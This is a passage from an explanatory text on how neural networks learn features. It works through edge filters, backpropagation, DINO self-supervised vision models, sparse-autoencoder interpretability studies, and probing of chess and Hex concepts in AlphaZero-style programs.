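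Learning starts only when a classifier uses pictures that people have labelled "person" or "no person" to find a weight for each of the 3,780 numbers. It might give a large positive weight to vertical edges where legs usually are. This is learned weighting, as in Samuel's program, and it has the same limitation. HOG keeps almost no information about colour, for example, so no choice of weights will reliably separate a ripe tomato from a green one of the same shape. Dalal and Triggs, not the classifier, improved the features by comparing many cell sizes and numbers of directions.

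### Learning an edge filter

The simplest edge detector is a filter, a short list of weights that a program slides along the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and a filter with weights −1, 1:

- (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0
- (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1
- (−1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0

The output is 0, 1, 0, which marks the place where dark meets light. An engineer can easily write this filter. But it is also the same calculation that a unit in a neural network performs, so a network could learn the weights instead. (Sliding one filter over the whole image is itself a choice that people make for the network.)

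Suppose the filter starts with the weights 0 and 0.5. It should output 1 for the pair of pixels 0, 1, which is an edge, and 0 for the pair 1, 1, which isn't. To keep the arithmetic short, let the loss be the square of the error. For the edge, the output is (0 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, so the loss is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

The next step is to calculate how the loss would change if the second weight, w, changed a little. The loss is (w − 1)², and its slope is 2(w − 1). When w is 0.5, the slope is −1, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent, the standard method of training, moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − (0.1 × −1) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.16. The first weight stays at 0 because it multiplied a brightness of 0 and had no effect on the output.

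For the pair 1, 1, the output is now 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, which is too high. The slope is 1.2 for both weights, and the same step size takes them to −0.12 and 0.48. This undoes the improvement in the second weight, but if the two examples keep alternating, the weights gradually settle on values that work for both. After 50 rounds they are about −0.99 and 0.99, which is almost exactly the engineer's filter.

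### Passing the error back

In this example, a person identified which pairs of pixels were edges. When a network learns to recognise dogs, the label is only "dog", and many layers may separate the edge filters from the output. Training therefore requires working out how much each early weight contributed to the error. The usual method is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986.

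The smallest possible case has one pixel, one unit in the middle and one output. The pixel has brightness x = 1. The middle unit multiplies it by w = 0.5 and gets h = 0.5, and the output unit multiplies that by v = 0.8 and gets y = 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the loss is 0.36. Backpropagation starts at the output and works towards the pixel:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output y is 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2.
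2. The weight v multiplied h, which was 0.5, so its slope is −1.2 × 0.5 = −0.6.
3. The output rises by 0.8 for each unit that h rises, so the slope for h is −1.2 × 0.8 = −0.96.
4. The weight w multiplied x, which was 1, so its slope is −0.96 × 1 = −0.96.

With a step size of 0.1, v becomes 0.86 and w becomes 0.596. The output rises to about 0.51, and the loss falls to about 0.24. In symbols, the slope for the early weight is

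∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y × v × x,

which is the chain rule from calculus. Since v appears in this formula, the change in the early weight depends on what the later layer does with its output. If v had been negative, the same label would have pushed w down. When a unit feeds into many later units, the program adds up the slopes that come back from all of them.

One pass backwards through the network gives the slope for every weight and takes only about two or three times as long as computing the output. This makes it practical to train millions of weights at once. Samuel had lacked a way for a program to generate its own terms. Backpropagation also provided this, because it changes the features and their weights in the same step.

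### From edges to objects

A filter that covers a few pixels can detect an edge but not an ear. Units in later layers can detect larger things because they combine the outputs of earlier units. Suppose a unit receives 1 from an earlier unit when there is a horizontal edge and 1 from another when there is a vertical edge beside it. It adds the two, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both edges are present and 0 otherwise, so the unit is a crude corner detector. Without the subtraction and the cut-off at zero, the stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum.

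The region of the image that a unit depends on also grows from layer to layer. If every filter covers 3 by 3 positions, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. Many networks shrink the image between layers, which makes the region grow much faster. A feature for ears can form only where units depend on a region big enough to contain an ear, and a feature for dogs' heads can then build on it. Early features tend to be general because a curve detector helps the network recognize wheels, eyes and teacups, and the error signals from all of these push the same weights towards detecting curves.

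None of this guarantees that the features in the middle layers will correspond to parts that people can name or would want the network to use. But *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) cites many earlier studies that found roughly the expected order, with colours and textures in the early layers and objects in the later ones.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton convinced most of the field with AlexNet, the network they entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest used about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, drawn from the larger ImageNet collection. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed descriptors. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters became edge detectors at various angles,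 which nobody had programmed. Researchers soon found that learned features like these also worked well on other tasks, as Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) recount in *DINOv3*.

### Learning without category names

AlexNet still needed people to label over a million photographs. Self-supervised learning removes this step by creating the training target from the images themselves. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. One trains the network to fill in the missing pixels of a partly hidden image, another to predict its own internal features for the hidden parts, and a third to remove random noise added to the image. Meta's DINO family of networks learns mainly by comparing different views of the same image.

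Most DINO networks are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and exchanges information between the patches in every layer. One extra list, the class token, collects information about the image as a whole. DINO training then works roughly as follows:

1. A program takes two large random crops from one photograph and alters their colours.
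2. One network, the "student", processes the first crop. A second network with the same layout, the "teacher", processes the other.
3. Each network spreads a probability of 1 over thousands of output slots, which have no names and no meaning at the start.
4. Training changes the student's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent ones.

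The student could succeed by producing the same output for every photograph, so the method also adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep any one slot from dominating.

There is a plausible explanation for why this leads to categories, though it's hard to test directly. One crop of a dog photograph might contain mostly the head and the other mostly the back, so the two networks' outputs can match only if they use features that the whole dog shares. A network also has too few weights to treat millions of photographs as separate cases, and a feature that works for many dogs uses fewer weights than a separate one for each photograph.

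Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, trained the same large vision transformer on ImageNet with different parts of the method removed to test which ones matter. To measure how readable the categories were, they found the ten labelled images whose internal activity was most similar to each test image's and checked whether these gave the right category. This involves no further training, so the labels only supply names for groups the network has already formed. They also measured whether the network gave matching features to matching parts, such as the left ears of two different cats.

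| Training method | Right category | Parts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of the same image | 72.4% | 31.2% |
| The same, plus eight small crops | 79.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus predicting the features of hidden patches | 80.4% | 42.5% |
| Predicting hidden patches without comparing whole views | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Comparing two large crops was therefore enough to produce most of the category structure, while predicting hidden patches was almost useless by itself. The position of the crops also mattered. When both networks received the same crop with different colours, the share of parts matched fell to 20.1%. When the crops came from two different photographs of the same category, it fell to 7.3%, even though this pairing gives the network category information that DINO normally lacks. This score measures parts, so the last result doesn't show that the categories became harder to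 read.

These networks had some indirect help from people. People chose ImageNet's photographs to illustrate categories, so each photograph usually shows one main object, and two large crops of it will nearly always contain parts of that object. Two crops of a photograph of a busy street would be much less likely to show the same thing.

Researchers more often read categories out with a probe, a simple model trained to recover a named concept from a network's internal activity. The usual kind is a weighted sum of the network's features. People choose the labels for the probe, but the network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can only separate categories that the network's features already come close to separating. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the original DINO reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet with this kind of probe. Parts of its internal activity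 also traced the outlines of objects, although nobody had given it outlines. Siméoni and colleagues have since trained a version with 7 billion weights and report that self-supervised networks have reached the accuracy at which networks trained with labels levelled off.

Researchers can find categories in a network without training a probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measures how well the sign of a single number in a network's activity, positive or negative, picks out a broad category such as primates. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In DINOv2, the successor to DINO, at least one number scored above 0.7 for nine of the twelve categories tested. A network trained with labels did better on most of the categories, and typically had 12 numbers above 0.7 for each one, compared with 5 in DINOv2. Labels seem to sharpen the categories, but much of the structure is there without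 them. Dogs were one of DINOv2's exceptions, with a best score of 0.67, so even a familiar category may not have a number of its own.

### Looking for the features

A probe shows that a network's activity contains enough information to identify a cat, but not which features the network has formed. Researchers can look for those features by checking which images activate each unit, but the results are often confusing because the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks have more features than units, so they represent each feature as a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap.

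Researchers try to separate these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that they train on the activity of the network they want to study. It learns a dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than there are numbers in the activity, and rebuilds each piece of activity a as a weighted sum:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training pushes the weighted sum of dictionary patterns to be accurate while keeping nearly all of the weights z at zero, which is what "sparse" means. Each pattern is then a candidate concept, and researchers guess its meaning by looking at the images that give it the largest weights.

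An autoencoder can usually rebuild the same activity in more than one way. Suppose the activity is a pair of numbers, and a photograph of a black cat produces (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this by adding a pattern for "black", (1, 0), to a pattern for "cat", (0, 1), or by using a single pattern for "black cat", (1, 1). The second solution is sparser, so training may favour it even if the network computes the colour and the animal separately. For this sort of reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder does not reveal "the" unique set of features.

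### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used this method to extract a dictionary of 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. They ran about 1.4 million ImageNet images through the network, which represents each image as 261 lists of 768 numbers, with 256 lists for patches and 5 for the image as a whole. The autoencoder could use only eight concepts for each list, but it accounted for over 88% of the variation. Ordinary autoencoders tend to give a different dictionary with each training run, so the team required every concept to be a blend of activity that real images had produced.

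They then trained probes for three tasks and calculated which concepts contributed most to each. For recognising categories, the important concepts included many objects and parts of objects. But for several animals, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three concepts was active over most of the picture except on the animal. When the researchers removed the animal, the concept stopped responding to the background as well. They named these "Elsewhere" concepts, and they interpret them as meaning roughly that there is a rabbit, for example, in the picture but not in this patch. An engineer would probably not think to list this as a feature for recognising rabbits. It also means that a map of where a concept is active can be misleading, since this one would suggest that the network recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

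The second task was to divide an image into objects, and the 50 most important concepts for it all followed the borders of objects. The third was to estimate distance. DINOv2's training included no information about distance, but Fel and colleagues edited images to remove one kind of clue at a time and found three groups of concepts that help with the task. One group responded to perspective lines, one to shadows and shading, and one to abrupt changes in fine detail. The network learned to use these clues without its programmers specifying them, though vision scientists already knew that people use clues like these.

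Hundreds of other concepts were active only in four extra lists that the network keeps for general information. These concepts seemed to represent properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur or the type of lens.

Fel and colleagues question whether their dictionary describes the network correctly. The method assumes that concepts are mostly independent patterns that add up, but many patterns in the dictionary were similar to each other, and some came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. They suggest that the network may instead represent a patch as a mixture of typical examples, so that a patch might be near "rabbit" among the animals and near "brown" among the colours. With only ten typical examples per image, such mixtures could rebuild the network's activity about as well as a sparse autoencoder. They say this result is compatible with their hypothesis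 but doesn't prove it.

### Do sparse autoencoders split or invent concepts?

More seriously, some of the 32,000 concepts may exist only in the autoencoder. In 2026 several groups tested whether the concepts that sparse autoencoders find are present in the network being studied.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each one recovered. In their more realistic test, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts, and this includes the 88% figure for the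 DINOv2 dictionary. That dictionary was based on BatchTopK, one of the three worst types, though the extra requirement Fel and colleagues added may have helped.

The same team trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These partly random versions did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their concepts could be interpreted and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well researchers could use them to edit the model's knowledge. However, one of the random versions could still turn each pattern by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which allows a lot of learning. The results probably cast more doubt on the tests than on all the concepts found with sparse autoencoders.

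A more direct test for vision is to change one attribute in an image and see whether the right dictionary entry responds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this with photographs of birds whose attributes people had recorded. They first matched each attribute to the dictionary entries that best predicted it. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off accordingly. Trained autoencoders passed this test far more often than untrained ones, whose score was close to zero. At least some entries therefore respond to the attribute people think they represent.

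Klotz and colleagues also found good evidence of splitting. A combination of up to three dictionary entries matched a human attribute better than any single entry did. "Striped belly", for instance, might be divided between an entry for stripes and one for bellies. Larger dictionaries often matched the recorded attributes better but responded less reliably to the edited images. This gives some reason to be wary of Fel and colleagues' dictionary of 32,000 entries, although the largest that Klotz and colleagues tested had 4,096, and Fel and colleagues trained theirs on far more images. Even the best autoencoders matched the attributes much less well than probes trained on the labels, so a good deal of what the network represents does not show up as separate dictionary entries.

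Splitting happens partly because the usual method handles each patch of an image separately, so nothing in the training favours one concept that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, changed the training so that neighbouring patches tend to share concepts. With one common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, the performance of the best concept for each category rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a probe could achieve. The new version rebuilt the activity less accurately, mainly in the fine detail. This is further evidence that accurate rebuilding and meaningful concepts are different goals.

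Splitting can also affect the relation between general and specific concepts. If a dictionary has an entry for chickens, the entry for birds may stop responding to chickens, because using both would be less sparse. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found this problem in every type of sparse autoencoder they could assess, and most hierarchies had only two levels. Some groupings made sense, such as birds, then chickens, then roosters, hens and eggs, although angels also came under birds. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, one general concept covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, probably because of the English word "pool" in the captions rather than anything visible.

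These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers had a reliable measure of whether a concept is meaningful. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures for vision autoencoders and found that most of them hardly agreed with each other. They proposed a new measure, in which a language model describes a concept and then predicts where the concept will be active. In a small survey, the new measure's scores agreed moderately well with those of people doing the same task, but the survey covered only two concepts, "branches" and "water".

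Autoencoders also produce partly different dictionaries when researchers retrain them from a new random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the concepts that reappear carry most of the useful information. Those that don't reappear have little effect individually, but together they tend to cover the same part of the network's activity each time, so they aren't pure noise. The autoencoder is therefore often dividing up the same activity differently rather than inventing concepts.

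### How features change during training

Dictionaries like the one for DINOv2 describe a network after training, but Järve and colleagues followed features while a network was learning. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the images. Unlike DINOv2, this network learned from labels, and by the end it classified 72.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers saved copies of it throughout training and trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 960 candidate features, for each layer of each copy.

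They then had to decide which features in different layers and at different times were the same. For each feature, they ranked 50,000 test images by how strongly it responded to them, then compared the rankings. Because separately trained autoencoders can divide up the same activity differently, they also applied each autoencoder directly to other layers and copies, and kept whichever comparison gave the better match. They counted a feature as having migrated if the layer where it was easiest to find changed by more than one layer.

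Features migrated mostly early in training and towards the earlier layers, so a feature could first become detectable in a late layer and later be detectable nearer the input. In the parts of the network where migration was strongest, features moved about two and a half layers on average. Movement towards later layers was rare and never involved more than 4% of the features from any layer and epoch. The later layers stabilized sooner and more completely than the early ones, but features from the early layers tended to last longer. A second network, trained on a version of ImageNet with only ten broad categories, showed roughly similar patterns.

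The features also became more specialised. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as belonging to one category if it responded at least twice as strongly to that category as to any other. Of the 825 features they tracked from the first epoch, 70 (about 8%) met this standard, compared with 461 of the 1,406 (about 33%) from the last epoch. The number of features for small families of related categories rose from none to 42. Some increase was expected, because training rewarded the network for telling 1,000 labelled categories apart. But the labels didn't specify any features, and most of the final features still belonged to no single category.

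The study covers only one small network per dataset, looks only at the class token, and depends on a tool that can split features or miss them. It has not been repeated with other random starts or with self-supervised training. The growth in specialised features is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact routes individual features took through the layers are much less certain.

### Which degree of "beyond" this is

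Networks like these go beyond their programmers in the third degree, by forming learned concepts. The best evidence comes from the simplest tests, such as classifying photographs by looking up similar images. This method places four out of five ImageNet photographs in the right category when it uses a DINO network, which is never given category names. The evidence for particular features inside the network is weaker, though the tests with edited images suggest that many are real.

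Almost none of this counts as new knowledge. The tests use categories and attributes that people had already named, so they could hardly have found anything new. People may never have thought of an "Elsewhere" concept before, but this new way of finding rabbits adds no facts about them.

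## How does a network learn game strategy from the rules and its own play?

The vision networks learned from photographs that people had taken and selected. In a board game, a program can produce its own examples by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won. Samuel had already used self-play for checkers in the 1950s, but he had to write the features himself.

The most famous later attempt was at Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that Go programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years and experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years away. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

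### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo still depended heavily on human knowledge, and DeepMind removed most of it over the next two years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the Go versions. The original AlphaGo had two networks. The policy network, which gave a probability for each possible move, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. The value network estimated who would win. AlphaGo also used features that people had designed, and it judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end.

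| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Other knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Yes, to train the policy network | Yes | Rules |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes, as a starting point | Yes | Rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | None | None | Rules, the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | None | None | Rules, the grid, typical game length and number of legal moves |

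*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains that DeepMind did without human knowledge because, for some problems, it may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". AlphaGo Zero didn't need it. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, and a larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. The second result is more informative because Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network. But unlike Zero, Master also used human games, hand-made features and quick play-outs, and the match can't show which of these held it back.

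In another experiment, the team isolated the effect of learning from human games by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict human moves. It chose the same move as professionals 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Imitating experts is evidently a different skill from playing well, though it is a good start.

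In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, trained a separate network for each game but used nearly identical settings for all three. It also stopped using rotated and reflected boards, which don't work in chess because pawns only move forward.

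### One cycle of AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, called p. The other is a single number v, which predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network gives p and v for the current position.
2. A tree search uses the network to explore what might happen next, and produces improved move probabilities, called π.
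3. The program chooses a move using π and continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π, and v closer to z, for positions from recent games.

The improved network plays the next games, so the search starts from better guesses and gives better targets. The loss is

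loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is minus the sum of each move's π multiplied by the logarithm of its p. It is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. The last term is a small penalty on large weights (θ stands for all the weights), which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

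Suppose White has three possible moves. Move A takes a pawn, B brings a knight to the centre and C retreats a bishop. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it estimates v at 0.1, a slight advantage for White.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the answer to update its average for every move along the line. At each point, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

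U = k × p × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move).

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, and k is a constant that sets how much to explore. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, while U favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After ten simulations, with k set to 1, the numbers might be:

| Move | p | Tries | Q | U | Q + U |
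|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The eleventh simulation therefore tries B. Perhaps the search has found that taking the pawn lets Black trap White's queen, a threat the network had missed. If the search ends after trying A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, π is each move's share of the 800 tries, which is 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C.

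White plays B and eventually wins, so z is 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is

−(0.25 × log 0.6 + 0.70 × log 0.3 + 0.05 × log 0.1) ≈ 1.09,

which gives a total of about 1.90, ignoring the penalty. Suppose that training changes p to 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, and v to 0.2. The two terms fall to 0.64 and 0.91, and the total to about 1.55. (A real step would change the outputs for any one position much less, since it averages over 4,096 positions.) The next time a similar position comes up, the search will look at the knight move sooner, which leaves more simulations for examining what happens after it.

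Samuel had to fix the value of the pieces so that his program couldn't succeed just by making its evaluations consistent with each other. AlphaZero doesn't need a fixed piece value because the rules determine the game's result, z, and a network that predicted the same result, v, for every position would be wrong about most games that someone won. Training can start from random weights partly because the rules correctly score even the nearly random first games, and the side with more pieces probably wins more of them.

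AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with hand-made features, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine or at judging them.

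AlphaGo Zero's ratings suggest how much of its skill was in the network and how much came from search. On the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about 75% of the time, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability without looking ahead, scored 3,055. Search therefore added 2,130 points, but the network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144.

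### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

A network that plays chess well must compute something useful about a position, but a chess player might not recognise what it computes. Vision networks might form human concepts because people chose the photographs and labels used to train them. AlphaZero trained without human games, so any human concepts in its network must have come from the rules and its own play.

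In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used probes to look for such concepts. They defined a concept as any formula that assigns a number to a position. Some of their more than 200 concepts were simple, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish, whose programmers had already written formulas for features such as mobility and king safety.

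To test for mobility, for example, they took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated each one's mobility with Stockfish's formula. They ran the same positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 main layers produced. For each layer, they then trained a probe to predict mobility from a weighted sum of these numbers, with a penalty that kept most of the probe's weights at zero. Finally, they tested the probe on positions it had not seen. The score for a concept like this is

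r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A high probe score alone doesn't show that AlphaZero learned a concept, because the input already contains all the information about a position. A layer can only make some of that information easier to read. The team therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. For many concepts, probes were more accurate on AlphaZero's layers than on the raw board.

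They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved throughout training. For each concept, they plotted the probe's score against layer and training step, in what they call a what-when-where plot. The plot for Stockfish's overall evaluation is almost flat for the first 16,000 of a million steps. It then climbs until about step 128,000, and r² exceeds 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, which is surprisingly high given how differently the two programs were developed.

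Probes for whether the opponent is threatening checkmate became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead before any search. For some other concepts, including threats in general, probe scores peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The probes couldn't detect some concepts at any layer, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop.

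McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's predictions of Stockfish's evaluation were furthest off. In all 12 such positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because Stockfish's search works through captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network can't rely on its search in the same way, so it seems to take the possible capture into account.

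### The order in which AlphaZero learned

The team predicted the network's evaluation, v, from a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts and tracked the weights through training to see which concepts mattered. Material (the total value of the pieces) became important first, at about step 16,000, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at about step 32,000 and later. Step 32,000 is about 3% of the way through the run, though the paper calls this "relatively late in training". In a separate analysis using only the number of each type of piece, the relative values of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens approached those in chess books by about step 128,000.

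Kramnik reached similar conclusions from sample games between copies of AlphaZero at different stages of training, which he studied before seeing any of these results. He thought that the copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it evaluated material better, that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety, and that by step 128,000 the network was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. His agreement with the probes is good evidence that they were tracking something real, since he was judging the program's play and not the contents of its layers.

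The network learned its openings during a short period of training. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave all opening moves roughly similar probabilities. It then adopted 1. e4, the popular advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability of four standard replies to this move rose from about 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues think the network first had to learn enough about the value of pieces for a good opening to bring a real advantage. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the network was still learning from its original random games, because the copy generating the games had by then been replaced 25 times by newer ones. But they also say the timing would change with the training settings.

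A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots, so the order in which these concepts appear probably depends more on chess and the training method than on chance, although this is based on only two runs. Networks could still prefer very different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black usually answers White's third move by bringing out a second knight or by pushing a pawn to attack White's bishop. Of four trained networks, two gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move more than 85%. Chess theorists consider the two moves about equally good, so game results would not push every run towards the same one.

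AlphaZero's development also differed from the history of human chess. In the recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always starts with 1. e4, and the alternatives became popular only later. AlphaZero started by trying every first move and then narrowed its choices. The variety of first moves can be expressed as the number of equally likely moves that would be just as varied. By this measure, human play went from about 1.3 moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero went from 20 to between 7 and 8. The comparison is narrow because it covers only openings, there are just 135 early games, and AlphaZero's figure includes randomness that its designers added so that it would keep exploring.

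Go players learn early on about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board in a zigzag. AlphaGo Zero learned about them only much later in its training, after many things that people find harder. Part of the reason might be that a ladder can run the whole length of the board, and a network whose filters cover 3 by 3 points needs many layers to connect one end with the other.

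### Does the network use the concepts?

A probe finds only a correlation, so, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish that the network uses a concept, or even that it represents that concept and not something that usually goes with it. For example, a king is usually safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe for king safety might partly be detecting whether the queens are still there. Predicting v from the concepts has the same weakness. A remedy would be to change one concept and see what happens, but in chess it is hard to change only one. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

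In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play in a simpler game, Hex. Players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to build a chain between their two sides of the board wins. The team studied an AlphaZero-style program that another researcher had trained on a 9 by 9 board. They chose nine concepts that people teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect the pair. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other to complete the connection.

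For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes on them. They compared the results with those of probes trained on the same boards with the cells shuffled, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. To test play, they built another 100 boards per concept. On the boards for the seven useful patterns, such as the bridge, the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all seven to win.

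The other two concepts concern cells that are not worth filling. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever takes it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one side already. Probes read these concepts less accurately, and the fully trained program still played pointless moves of this kind in about 25% of the tests. The program may understand the concepts and still play such moves, because the loss doesn't reward a quick win or penalize a wasted move in a won position. In one position that the program had already virtually won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games.

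The search also began to pass the tests of play before the probes improved. This fits how training works, since the search can find that a bridge holds by trying the moves, and training then pushes the network's p towards the search's π. The network gradually learns to recognise the concept without looking ahead.

These tests are better evidence than probes alone that the program uses a concept, but Lovering and colleagues did not check whether it misplays a bridge when its network fails to recognise one. They also note that a program could pass all seven winning tests with the cruder idea of blocking an opponent who is about to win. The program's results varied between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered at least somewhat.

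In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested whether probes detect general concepts or only familiar positions. They used Chess960, which has nearly the same rules as ordinary chess but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Strong players labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The team trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

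Accuracy fell for every concept and every type of probe. The best type was 83.6% accurate at detecting knight outposts in ordinary positions and 72.4% accurate in Chess960 positions. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but the drops in its detailed results are only about 1 to 12 percentage points. Guessing would presumably give about 50%, so the best probes kept most of their advantage over chance. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. This seems too strong, because the probes had also been trained only on ordinary positions and may account for some of the drop. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, but they had very few positions to learn from.

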